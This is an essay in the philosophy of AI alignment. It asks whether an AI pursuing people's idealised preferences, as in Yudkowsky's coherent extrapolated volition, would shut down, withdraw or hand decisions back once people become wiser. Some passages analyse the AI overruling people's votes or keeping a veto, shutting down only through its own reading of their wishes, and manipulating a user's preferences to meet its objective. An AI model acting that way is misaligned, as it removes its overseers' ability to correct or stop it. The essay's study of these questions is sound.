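# Would an AI That Pursues Idealised Human Preferences Stop Acting Once Humans Had Improved?

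## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI with an idealised-preference objective aims to bring about what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had more self-control, which may differ from what they ask for today. Yudkowsky (2004) set out the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, usually called CEV, in which a superintelligent AI acts on the idealised wishes that humankind would agree on.

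People are often ignorant, biased and inconsistent, and sometimes self-destructive, so an AI that simply obeyed them could do things they would later regret. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, gives this as the reasoning behind coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI should pursue people's idealised preferences.

Suppose the AI succeeds, and part of its success is making people wiser. They learn facts that only the AI knew, reason more carefully, and keep their resolutions. They now make fewer of the errors that justified the AI, and it is unclear what remains for it to do. On one view, nothing remains, because the AI exists to make up for bad choices and people now choose well. On another view, it has as much reason to act as before, because its goal was to bring about what wise people want, which includes a great many things.

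### Actual and idealised preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Economists commonly infer preferences from choices, so if someone picks an apple over a pear, they conclude that the person prefers the apple. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how this idea of "revealed preferences" spread into machine learning, where systems use human choices to infer a score to maximise. If choosing a thing always shows that you prefer it, as the strict form of the idea holds, you can never choose against your preferences, even by mistake.

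Idealised preferences, which are what a person would want if they were improved in specified ways, do leave room for them. Extrapolation means working out those preferences from facts about the actual person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, so you bring that. You used your model of your friend and a fact about the refrigerator to work out what your friend would have asked for if they had known what was in it.

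Arbital lists three ways to extrapolate a person's preferences: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some extra self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes they want this out of goodness, might change their mind if they saw how much of their motive is bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

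Some of these steps lead further from the actual person than others. Yudkowsky measures the distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to that person. At short distance, the person would readily agree once told. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks only the short distance is safe between friends, because humans extrapolate unreliably and have a strong tendency to meddle in other people's lives. In his view, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should get to decide. He does not apply this rule to a machine that grants wishes, because the machine would then carry out a disastrous wish whenever the wisher was stubborn enough.

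### The objective in its basic form

To turn idealised preferences into something an AI can pursue, the simplest method is to borrow from expected utility theory. A utility function assigns a real number to each possible consequence, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). A higher number marks a consequence that the person prefers. A probability function gives the chance of each consequence. Write *U*\* for the utility function of the idealised person. For each action *a* open to it, the AI multiplies the *U*\* of every consequence *o* by the chance that *a* leads to *o*, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total:

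$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U^{*}(o)$$

The actual person enters the calculation in two places. The AI works out *U*\* from facts about that person, and the person is part of the world, so their choices affect which consequences follow. The formula has no term for what the person asks for or how wise they are.

It is doubtful that one number can represent everything a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes hold values with no common scale, so there may be no complete ranking for a utility function to represent. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI to human aspirations. It accepts using idealised wants in place of actual ones but objects to letting wants decide everything. An AI guided only by idealised wants would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception. The paper would rule this out by requiring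 honesty, accuracy, competence and lawfulness, whatever anyone's idealised self wants. The question of whether the AI would stop acting arises even if *U*\* has none of these problems.

### Fred and the boxes

Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person wants in the idealised sense. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

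The guidance gap is the difference between what people choose and what their idealised selves would choose. In the diamond example, telling Fred where the diamond is closes the gap. Yudkowsky also gives an example in which the gap is harder to close. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. To make the choices his idealised self would make, Fred would have to change in character, not just learn a fact.

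Yudkowsky lists six things a helper might do about the boxes: advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him choose wrongly so that he learns to take more care. Most of these get Fred the diamond, but they differ in what he learns. After the advice or the look inside, he knows where the diamond is, and after the wrong choice he may choose better next time. After the quiet transfer, he is as ignorant as before and will need the same help with the next pair of boxes. An AI could serve *U*\* like this indefinitely without improving anyone. But if idealised people care about understanding their own lives, *U*\* would rank the quiet transfer lower.

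Suppose Fred has looked and knows that the diamond is in box B. He asks for B, as his idealised self would, so he needs no further advice. Suppose also that box B is locked and only the AI has a key, though Yudkowsky's story has no lock. Fred is right to want the box opened, but he can't open it himself. This is a capability gap, the difference between what people can bring about alone and what they can bring about with the AI.

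Suppose the diamond is worth 1 to the idealised Fred and anything else is worth 0. Fred always tries the box he believes holds the diamond. The AI can tell him where the diamond is, unlock box B, or do both.

| Fred's situation | AI does nothing | AI only advises | AI only unlocks | AI does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the diamond, no lock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong about the diamond, B locked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
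| Knows where it is, no lock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knows where it is, B locked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The AI's marginal contribution is how much better things go, by its objective, if it acts than if it does not. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar baseline, measuring an AI's influence on people against what would have happened under an "inaction policy", in which the AI always does nothing. In the table, the most the AI can contribute is 1 in every row except the third, where Fred has both the knowledge and an open box. Teaching Fred where the diamond is can even make the key more useful, because unlocking box B gains him nothing while he still goes to A, but gets him the diamond once he knows where it is.

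Improvement can narrow either gap. People may become better informed or kinder, or they may gain the power to act, as Fred would by learning to pick locks. Even where the AI's marginal contribution falls to zero, the formula does not require it to stop. Acting and not acting then score equally, so something else has to decide between them.

### Shutdown, withdrawal and handover

An AI can stop acting in at least three senses. In a shutdown, it stops running. In a withdrawal, it keeps running but intervenes only if someone asks or a disaster threatens. In a handover, it may remain as active as before, but it follows people's actual decisions instead of its extrapolation of what they would want.

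After a handover, Fred says "B", and the AI opens B because he said so. If he had said "A", it would have brought him the empty box. After a withdrawal, the AI leaves the boxes alone until he asks for the key. After a shutdown, nobody can turn the key, so Fred can't get the diamond even though he knows where it is.

A closed guidance gap is a reason for handover. If Fred's choices match those of his idealised self, an AI that follows his stated choices does exactly what it would do if it consulted his extrapolation, so Fred loses nothing when the AI does as he says. It is not a reason for shutdown, since an AI that follows Fred's choices might spend all day opening locks at his request.

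An AI might also withdraw because people may value doing things by their own effort. The idealised Fred may prefer that the actual Fred find the diamond himself, even if the actual Fred would prefer constant help. An AI that stands back for this reason is still acting on its extrapolation of Fred's preferences and has not deferred to the actual Fred's judgement. Nor does Fred need to have become wiser, since the AI may be leaving him alone so that he can make mistakes and learn from them.

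Shutting the AI down may be right even if Fred still chooses as badly as ever, for example because the AI extrapolates badly or because running it endangers people. If people still depend on the AI, they also lose more from a shutdown than from either of the other two options, because it removes the protection against disaster that a withdrawn AI would still provide, along with any work the AI could do on their instructions.

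Handover goes further than deference. A deferring AI lets a human approve or block actions it would otherwise take, but it can still base its proposals on its own extrapolation. Much of the mathematics of deference comes from assistance games, which are models in which an AI serves a human whose goals it has to learn.

### Fixed and tracking targets

People change over the years, and the formula does not specify which stage of a person's life determines *U*\*. A fixed target is set by the idealised preferences of people as they were at the start, and stays the same however they later change. A tracking target changes as people and their preferences change.

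An example from Carroll and colleagues can illustrate both fixed and tracking targets. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. Suppose that the earlier Alice, fully informed, would have put her health first, while the later Alice, equally well informed, would rather enjoy her meals and accept the risk. An AI with a fixed target refuses the order, and one with a tracking target places it. Carroll and colleagues draw the contrast for actual rather than idealised preferences. Their "initial reward" objective scores every moment by the person's first evaluations, while their "real-time reward" objective scores each moment by the evaluations the person holds then.

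Both choices have drawbacks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that alignment to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent longer-term commitments. It also argues that preferences form partly through interaction with the AI. This is a problem for a target that tracks preferences as they change, because an AI might then meet its objective by changing what people want. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

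It can also be hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses two groups of participants whose moral decisions depended on fewer features of the cases in later sessions. They may have stopped weighing all the information, in which case an AI should use their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should use the later ones.

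The fixed and tracking targets agree when people change only by learning facts and reasoning better. The idealised version of the earlier person already had those facts and that reasoning, so *U*\* stays the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people also change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformation of their values, and that their later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. After such a change, a person may make no mistakes by their current values and still choose differently from their idealised earlier self, so under a fixed target the guidance gap stays open. Under a tracking target, the standard changes with the person, and the gap can close.

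### Three possible answers

Once people have improved, an idealised-preference objective may imply that the AI stops, be merely compatible with its stopping, or exclude it. The objective implies stopping if it and the improvement are enough on their own to make the AI stop. It is merely compatible with stopping if the AI stops under some assumptions that the objective leaves open, such as how much idealised people value doing things for themselves, and carries on under others. It excludes stopping if the AI carries on for as long as it has the objective, so that only something outside the objective, such as an off switch that humans control, can end its activity.

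One counterexample would refute the first answer or the third. Establishing the second requires two cases with the same kind of objective and the same improvement, where the AI stops in one but not in the other. The answer may also depend on the kind of stopping and on whether the target is fixed or tracking. For example, a proof that an AI would hand decisions over to wiser people would not show whether it would ever switch itself off.

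The answer also depends on how far humans improve. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. If there is no such endpoint, people might keep getting wiser without ever closing the guidance gap.

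## 1978 to 2003: what philosophers said about a person who becomes their ideal self

Philosophers first used idealised preferences to explain what it is for something to be good for a person. Loeb (1995) traces the approach to the intuitions that a person's good has to connect with what moves or could move that person, and that people's motives get better when they know the facts. Together these suggest that something is good for you if you would want it when fully informed. Rawls, Brandt and Railton developed theories of this kind from a suggestion of Sidgwick's. Rosati (1995) called them "Ideal Advisor" accounts, where the adviser is an improved version of you.

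These philosophers wanted to define a person's good, so they had to work out which of a person's needs remain when that person becomes fully informed. An AI that pursues idealised human preferences faces the same problem after it has made people wiser.

### Railton's dehydrated traveller

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which tourists often don't recognize from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would soon make him better and even help with his homesickness.

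Railton calls the actual person A. A+ is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, who makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition. The answer gives A's objective interests, and a thing is good for A if it satisfies one of them. Lonnie-Plus knows what the milk would do and how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear fluids, and might still want him to drink the fluids.

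On this account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks he can get, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them for him. Lonnie-Plus would want them for him because of those same facts.

### The conditional fallacy

Railton's question is about what A+ would want for A, and not about what A+ wants for himself. This wording avoids an error that Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, had found in several theories of knowledge and in Rawls's definition of "good". The error can arise when someone defines a fact about a person by what would be true if the person were different, because making the person different may remove the very fact in question. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, explains how it affects theories of reasons for action. With Yudkowsky's Fred, who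 doesn't know which box holds the diamond, it works like this:

1. Fred doesn't know where the diamond is, so it would be good for him to find out.
2. Suppose that a thing is good for Fred exactly when a fully informed Fred would want it for himself.
3. A fully informed Fred already knows where the diamond is, so he has no wish to find out.
4. It follows that finding out is not good for Fred, which contradicts the starting point.

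The definition is at fault because it counts only what Fred would want for himself if he already had the information, and he needs the information because he lacks it. An AI that followed this definition would stop before telling him anything. An argument for switching off an AI's guidance today because wise people would not want it would commit the same fallacy. Whether the AI should stop guiding people once they have become wise is a separate question.

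A similar mistake can make a helper do something useless. Egonsson (2006) imagines a parent buying a record for a daughter who wants hard rock. The parent believes classical music would give her deeper experiences if she gave it a chance, but knows she would never go through the training it takes. If the parent has to go by what she would prefer when informed, the classical record seems to be the only option. That record would suit her if she had the training, but without it she may never play it.

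Railton avoids both mistakes by asking what the ideal self would want in the actual person's condition. He points out that A+ wants no more information for himself, but would want it if he were in the place of the less informed A. Informed Fred would tell Fred to look in the boxes, and the musically trained daughter might well choose hard rock for her untrained self.

In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith calls the two approaches the "example model" and the "advice model". On the example model, I have reason to do what my ideal self wants to do in his own ideal circumstances. On the advice model, I have reason to do what he would want me to do in my actual circumstances. The table shows how both models apply to an AI that helps Lonnie, on the assumption that his ideal self is just as dehydrated as he is and asks for help only with what he can't do himself.

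| Lonnie's situation | AI on the example model | AI on the advice model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants milk, water within reach | Does nothing | Tells him he needs water |
| Wants milk, no water within reach | Fetches water | Tells him and fetches water |
| Knows he needs water, water within reach | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Knows he needs water, no water within reach | Fetches water | Fetches water |

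Whether the AI copies Lonnie's ideal self or takes that self's advice matters only while Lonnie is mistaken about what he needs. Once he knows, the AI still fetches him water on either model if he can't get any himself.

Smith thinks the example model is implausible, but Johnson (1997) defends it in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*. He argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that the advice model loses the link between a person's reasons and what would move that person if they were rational. The second objection matters less for an AI, which can act on an adviser's wishes whether or not those wishes would move the person it is helping.

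Railton's version still has a flaw, which the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) illustrates with an extreme case. Suppose A's strongest wish is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent. Learning more facts need not change this wish, so A+ has it too. But A+ is far more intelligent than A, so when he imagines being in A's condition he imagines a steep decline, and wants to die. This is terrible advice for A, who has not declined. Liz Harman suggested settling what the wish refers to before improving A, so that A+ wishes only never to be less intelligent than A. The post favours having A+ reason on the hypothesis that he is in A's condition and always has been.

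### When the person becomes the adviser

An ideal adviser may well advise people to become more like their ideal selves. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel worried that an ideal self might find ordinary life so limited that it would think its actual counterpart better off dead. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that the obvious advice would be to raise the ordinary person to the ideal self's level. This might have to happen in stages. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Shemmer argues that what an informed self could reasonably want you to want depends on what it could reliably convey to you. As you learned more, it could recommend more, until perhaps you knew everything it did.

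If Lonnie reaches that point, Railton's question is about what he would want himself to want in a condition he is already in. Railton describes a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same situation as Lonnie but wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. If Lonnie has become like Tad, he already wants what his adviser would recommend, so the advice is redundant. But Railton allows that people can keep a desire after learning that full reflection counts against it, so Lonnie might know all about dehydration and still crave milk. He may need more self-command as well as more knowledge.

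Even with both, he needs water. His interest in clear fluids depends on the state of his body and the drinks available, and learning about them changes neither. The interest ends when he has drunk enough. The same is true of wishes about the wider world. Someone who wants a disease cured still wants it cured after learning everything about it.

Some needs end with improvement. Robertson reports that Sobel, in later work, called a reason "fragile" if a person has it but their ideal self does not. Ignorance can give you a fragile reason to go to the library. Sobel's own example is a food that tastes so unusual that people are glad to have tried it but never want it again, so only people who haven't tasted it have a reason to. An AI that informs people, explains things and offers them new experiences acts largely on fragile reasons, and this work runs out as they improve. Lonnie's reason to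 drink is not fragile, because Lonnie-Plus would have it too if he were as dehydrated.

Improvement can also give an AI more to do. If the man who would rather die than decline actually becomes A+, returning to his old condition would be the decline he dreads, so he has a new reason to want his improvement protected.

Whether redundant advice gives an AI a reason to hand over decisions depends on what the ideal self is used for. Ideal-adviser theories use it to define a person's good. The LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 argues that CEV uses it more modestly, to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy what is good for a person. A perfect extrapolation would match the improved Lonnie's decisions, so the definition gives the AI no reason to prefer either. But if the extrapolation is only an estimate, the AI does better to ask Lonnie, because he is now the person whose wishes it was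 trying to estimate.

The AI would not be handing over control by asking him. It would be treating his decisions as the best evidence of his good, and it could return to its own estimate if it came to trust that more. His decisions would settle what the AI does only if its objective gave them that authority, perhaps because his ideal self wants to decide for himself. Railton's definition doesn't guarantee that his ideal self wants this.

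However, the AI need not wait until people know everything before taking their instructions. Robertson suggests that an adviser may sometimes be as ignorant as the person being advised, and need only recognise that ignorance. If Lonnie realises that he doesn't know why he feels ill, he can tell the AI to find out.

If the AI hands decisions to more than one person, it also needs to know whether improved people would agree. Smith argues that idealised desires can justify something only if everyone's converge, because otherwise they would be too arbitrary, though he accepts that they may not. Railton expects people to share interests only as far as they and their circumstances are alike. If he is right, Lonnie and Tad could both be fully informed and still want the last bottle of water, and following each person's decisions would not tell the AI who should get it.

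The case for withdrawal depends on what the improved person values. Suppose Lonnie and Tad are both fully informed and equally able to find water. Lonnie went abroad to prove he could manage by himself, while Tad only wants to feel better. Lonnie's ideal self might want the AI to leave him alone unless he is in danger, and Tad's might want it to bring him a drink. The AI would then withdraw from Lonnie and keep helping Tad, even though both men have improved in the same way and the AI applies the same theory to both. Withdrawal is therefore compatible with an ideal-adviser objective but doesn't follow from it.

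### Too many ideal selves

In a 1994 paper, Sobel challenges the assumption made so far that Lonnie-Plus is a single person with a single set of views. A person's outlook changes over the years, so there may be a different ideal self for each stage of life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their preferences against each other.

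Sobel also argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may leave you unable to judge another without bias. He considers an ideal self who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life after hundreds of others may be very unlike living it, so this ideal self could still misjudge that life. The process could also drive the ideal self mad. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

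Rosati saw the appeal of one standard that could rank even very different lives. But according to *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online outline of the debate, she doubted that the idea of a fully informed person is coherent. The outline also mentions a reply from a 1997 thesis by Beaulieu, who argues that someone with enough memory could appreciate the different viewpoints.

The post that crazy88 co-wrote suggests putting the ideal selves in a parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths of development, and let some of them vote and trade. This would combine their views without any version having to live every life. But if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, members picked at random might be mad too. A commenter also asks why voting should settle conflicts within one person when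 people don't accept it as a final answer to their conflicts with each other.

A better reply is to demand less of the ideal self. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires the ideal self to know less might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Many comparisons need very little information. For example, a commenter on Gwern's outline easily judges that Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, has a better day than Bob, who spends it under attack from angry baboons. Another commenter suggests that where informed versions of a person disagree, the lives may be incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Railton's theory already allows several options to be equally good. On this reply, a theory can't rank every possible life, but it still supports the advice to Lonnie about the milk.

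It also means there may be no definite point at which a person has improved enough. Suppose Lonnie is deciding whether to settle abroad. If he were fully informed at twenty-five, he would stay abroad, but if he were fully informed at sixty, he would go home. Both ideal selves would tell him to drink water, so he has learned enough about that once he sees why. But whichever country he chooses, he goes against what one of them would want, and learning more won't make his choice match what both want.

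Railton hoped to reach A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire. This assumed that the order of the changes would make no difference, which he admitted was a big "if". According to Gwern's outline, Loeb worried that learning enough could take lifetimes and that people's judgements might keep changing as they learned more.

It isn't clear which changes count as improvements. In the comments on *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, the post's author imagines that learning all the facts about snails would make people want to count blades of grass. He thinks this desire would have no authority, because nothing they learned gives them a reason for it. Another commenter replies that a defender of full-information theories could accept that counting grass would then be in those people's interest.

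If an AI were told to stop once people had improved enough, someone would therefore have to choose the threshold, because the theory doesn't supply one. The AI could instead hand over one question at a time, starting with those on which a person agrees with all of their ideal selves.

### How these theories reached AI

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, connect CEV to this philosophical tradition. They are looking for a goal that would be safe to give to an AI too powerful for humans to stop. To test moral theories, they imagine a "Golem Genie" that has immense power and enforces whatever principles you give it literally. If you told it to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. They think an AI told to satisfy people's desires might rewire those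 people to want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend "ideal preference" theories as a promising alternative, citing Brandt, Railton and Sobel, and treat CEV as one such theory. In one of their examples, Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want it. A goal based on the desires she would like to have might leave the cake out. They also argue that extrapolation leaves room for moral progress, which would stop if someone wrote a fixed list of present values into the AI.

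They list several unsolved problems, including which method of extrapolation to use, how far different people's values would converge, and how confident we can be that the machine would keep the extrapolated values while it improved itself. They do not list the question of what the machine should do with those values once the people had improved.

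## 2004: an AI meant to give way to people's own decisions

Yudkowsky had touched on that question eight years earlier. He makes four claims about how the AI's work might end, in different parts of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*:

- If people's extrapolated wishes are against having an AI that acts on extrapolated wishes, it replaces itself with something they do want, or goes through an "orderly shutdown".
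- It has an "intrinsic switchover to a direct voting system", for when people have grown up enough to handle one.
- It could be humanity's home for a while, to give people "a breathing space to grow up", but not forever.
- It would probably satisfice, which means settling for an outcome that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. It would give civilisation "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work.

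Only the switchover and the breathing space depend on people improving. The shutdown depends on people's extrapolated wishes, so it could come on the first day or never. Yudkowsky calls the satisficing a guess and the breathing space the best solution he can imagine for now. He warns that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

### How votes would come to settle what the AI does

Yudkowsky describes extrapolated volitions with three quantities, which he expects to replace with something better. Distance, as before, is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. The person's actual decision has a distance of zero. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. For example, there may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would turn down a banana if you got one but complain if you didn't.

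His argument for the switchover runs roughly as follows:

1. Direct voting is a bad idea at present because people's decisions don't fit their volitions.
2. A person's decision already counts for something in their extrapolated volition. But if their future self would predictably be horrified by it, the extrapolation may win despite its greater distance.
3. As people gain knowledge, intelligence, experience and wisdom, their decisions come to fit their volitions better.
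4. When the fit is good enough, their direct vote could determine their volition.
5. An AI that follows their volition then follows their vote.

He likes this argument because the AI would give way without a special rule. The AI does the same thing throughout, and the result changes because the people have changed.

Yudkowsky mentions only distance in this passage, but the argument also applies to muddle. The AI learns little from a vote if the voter would reject either result, and more once the voter has resolved the contradiction. Spread is different because if nobody can predict what wiser people would choose, the AI has no answer to substitute for people's own. Yudkowsky wants it to leave the options open and wait for them to decide. On such questions, people's decisions count from the beginning, even while people are still unwise.

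A vote can also be more exact than an extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree with some proposition. He thinks that might be enough to act on until people have grown up and can vote directly.

The claim that votes could "determine" volition is weak because it is ambiguous. It may mean only that votes become the best evidence of what people want, like the improved Lonnie's decisions, in which case the AI could still overrule them. Or it may mean that the vote settles what the volition is, leaving the AI no separate standard for correcting the vote. That would be a full handover to human decisions, but a close match between votes and volitions doesn't establish it. Yudkowsky probably hopes for the full handover, since he wants humanity to stay in charge of its own destiny.

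The switchover also needs a threshold, like any rule that waits for people to improve enough. Yudkowsky asks only that volitions be "not so incoherent" with decisions. But he also gives distant selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

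Under this rule, an AI would stop pushing people towards things long before it stopped holding them back. People might decide nearly everything by vote for centuries while the AI kept a veto over decisions they would predictably regret. Yudkowsky later made the rule optional, so the AI might not have this veto.

### Why a vote doesn't switch off the AI

A vote, like Fred's request for the locked box, may achieve nothing unless the AI is still running to carry it out. The switchover therefore supports, at most, the conclusion that the AI would hand decisions over to people. Concluding that it would shut down also requires assuming that people would rather be without the AI than have what it could still do for them.

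People might have a reason to want the AI to stop. In *objections to coherent extrapolated volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, XiXiDu argues that people's curiosity suffers if they no longer have to work things out for themselves. One commenter says the AI's mere existence causes the problem, because as long as people could ask it for the answer, anyone who still works on a problem has chosen to solve it the slow way. The commenter concludes that to fix this, the AI "would have to turn itself off".

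Other commenters disagree. One replies that the AI need only stop taking requests, which would be a withdrawal. Another is content with artificial problems, because art, sport, games and competition would go on. A third suggests that the damage is done once humanity can build such an AI, even if it never does. If so, switching the AI off wouldn't bring back the old kind of discovery, because people would know they could have had the answers. It might still help a little, since rebuilding an AI is much more trouble than asking one a question. How much that is worth depends on how much people care about unaided discovery, which an idealised-preference objective leaves open.

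They would also have to consider who else might build a superintelligence. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doesn't see how Yudkowsky's AI would stop other people from creating superintelligent minds by other methods if it can't find a reliable collective volition and so does nothing more. The same worry applies to an AI that shuts down after succeeding. Wise people who couldn't protect themselves against a dangerous new superintelligence might want the old AI to keep protecting them, in which case they would want it to withdraw rather than shut down.

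Wise people might have no use for the AI themselves but still want it to keep running for people who do. A commenter on XiXiDu's post takes CEV to work like Smith's advice model, with extrapolated selves advising actual ones. The orderly shutdown would then happen only if idealised people thought actual people were better off without the AI.

Yudkowsky describes other shutdowns that don't depend on anyone wanting them. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He also writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," meaning that the programmers may abandon the AI before they set it irrevocably in motion, but may not adjust it to get an outcome they like better.

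They could leave this decision to a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. This check matters because the AI would rely on its extrapolation of people's wishes to decide whether to shut itself down, and an AI that badly misread those wishes could also misread their wish to be rid of it. But the judge could be wrong too. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and says even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is sure that something about a much better future would horrify people today, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He leaves open whether a Last Judge is needed.

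If humanity grew wise while CEV was running, neither the judge nor the programmers' off switch would help people end the AI. The programmers would have no special role by then, and people could do so only through the AI's interpretation of their wishes or, after the switchover, by voting.

### An initial dynamic and a place to live

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that extrapolates volition a "dynamic", and the programmers write the initial one. He wants it to be able to answer a request such as "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The answer might be an improved CEV, a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure or a constitution.

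He also thinks CEV could serve as what he calls a Nice Place to Live, in which the AI would choose a small set of background rules for the world and let people decide the details of their own lives. The rules would work like laws of nature. One such rule today is that everyone ages, weakens and dies, and he would like to see the opposite. People could learn all the rules in a reasonable time and use them to plan. An AI that maintained such rules might never stop working, even if it didn't tell anyone what to do.

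Yudkowsky admits that he confused these two purposes when he first wrote the essay and noticed within two days. He decided to keep the rules for a Nice Place to Live out of the initial dynamic because they are guesses, are hard to remove once built in, and matter only if humanity wants to live inside its own volition.

The breathing space is therefore a prediction. Yudkowsky expects that humanity, when asked, would choose to live under CEV for a time and then move on, but the initial dynamic has no timer and no instruction to leave once people have grown up. The orderly shutdown is also a prediction. The programmers have to make it possible, but it happens only if extrapolated people want it. If they wanted a permanent guardian, the initial dynamic would give them one.

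Yudkowsky guesses that the successor to the initial dynamic will have a Bill of Rights, which would limit voting. He thinks it might bind every later system that humankind votes for, forever, even if people change their minds. Later generations would then be unable to repeal it, however wise they became. The AI would have a fixed target for these rights. Elsewhere he expects CEV to change as humanity grows up and makes more decisions, which is a tracking target. The switchover needs a tracking target wherever people's later votes depart from what their earlier idealised selves wanted.

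The satisficing is also based on a guess about what people want. Yudkowsky thinks they would not want the AI to decide their future for them. He adds that an extrapolation gives a range of possible volitions instead of a single answer, so the AI could look for an option that is good enough across the whole range. For example, suppose three versions of what idealised people want are equally likely, each option gets a score out of 10 under each version, and 6 is good enough.

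| Option | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign society | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.3 |
| Stop an epidemic | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Do nothing during the epidemic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing once it is over | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An AI that maximises the average across all versions redesigns society, whether before or after the epidemic. An AI that looks for an option that is good enough on every version stops the epidemic. Doing nothing is then good enough too, so the AI may stop, but this rule doesn't require it to, since other options might also be good enough. It would need a further rule to make it stop, such as a preference for doing as little as possible.

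CEV also restrains the AI by letting it act only where people's extrapolated volitions largely agree. Yudkowsky guesses that agreement is more likely the more obvious the need is. People might all want to survive but want very different lives afterwards, so once the emergencies are over, there might be little agreement left for the AI to act on. But people may also come to share new aims as they settle questions that nobody could have predicted, and some of those aims may need the AI.

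### Atkins's objection

Samantha Atkins, whose questions Yudkowsky answers at the end of the essay, objected that the AI would be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity couldn't, without humanity becoming able to look after itself. She asked why humanity shouldn't recursively self-improve instead, by becoming smarter and using the gain to become smarter still.

Yudkowsky gives two replies. One is that humans would have built the AI to fix things, so humanity would be solving its own problems, though "on a highly abstract level". This addresses the complaint about who deserves the credit, but not the complaint that people would remain as they were, like a student who pays someone else to write an essay and learns nothing.

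Yudkowsky's stronger reply is that an AI could give people breathing space. People can't improve themselves if something kills them first, and an AI that keeps them alive gives them time. He accepts Atkins's goal here but thinks the AI should come first, though he allows that there may be a better way.

The plan works only if people grow up while the AI protects them, and Yudkowsky sees how they might not. If the AI argued with them or showed them its reasoning, they might start asking their extrapolated volitions for answers and stop inventing their own philosophies. He would rather it "shut up and help", and he doesn't think he should change his opinions to agree with it. He says he needs practice making decisions if he is to vote one day.

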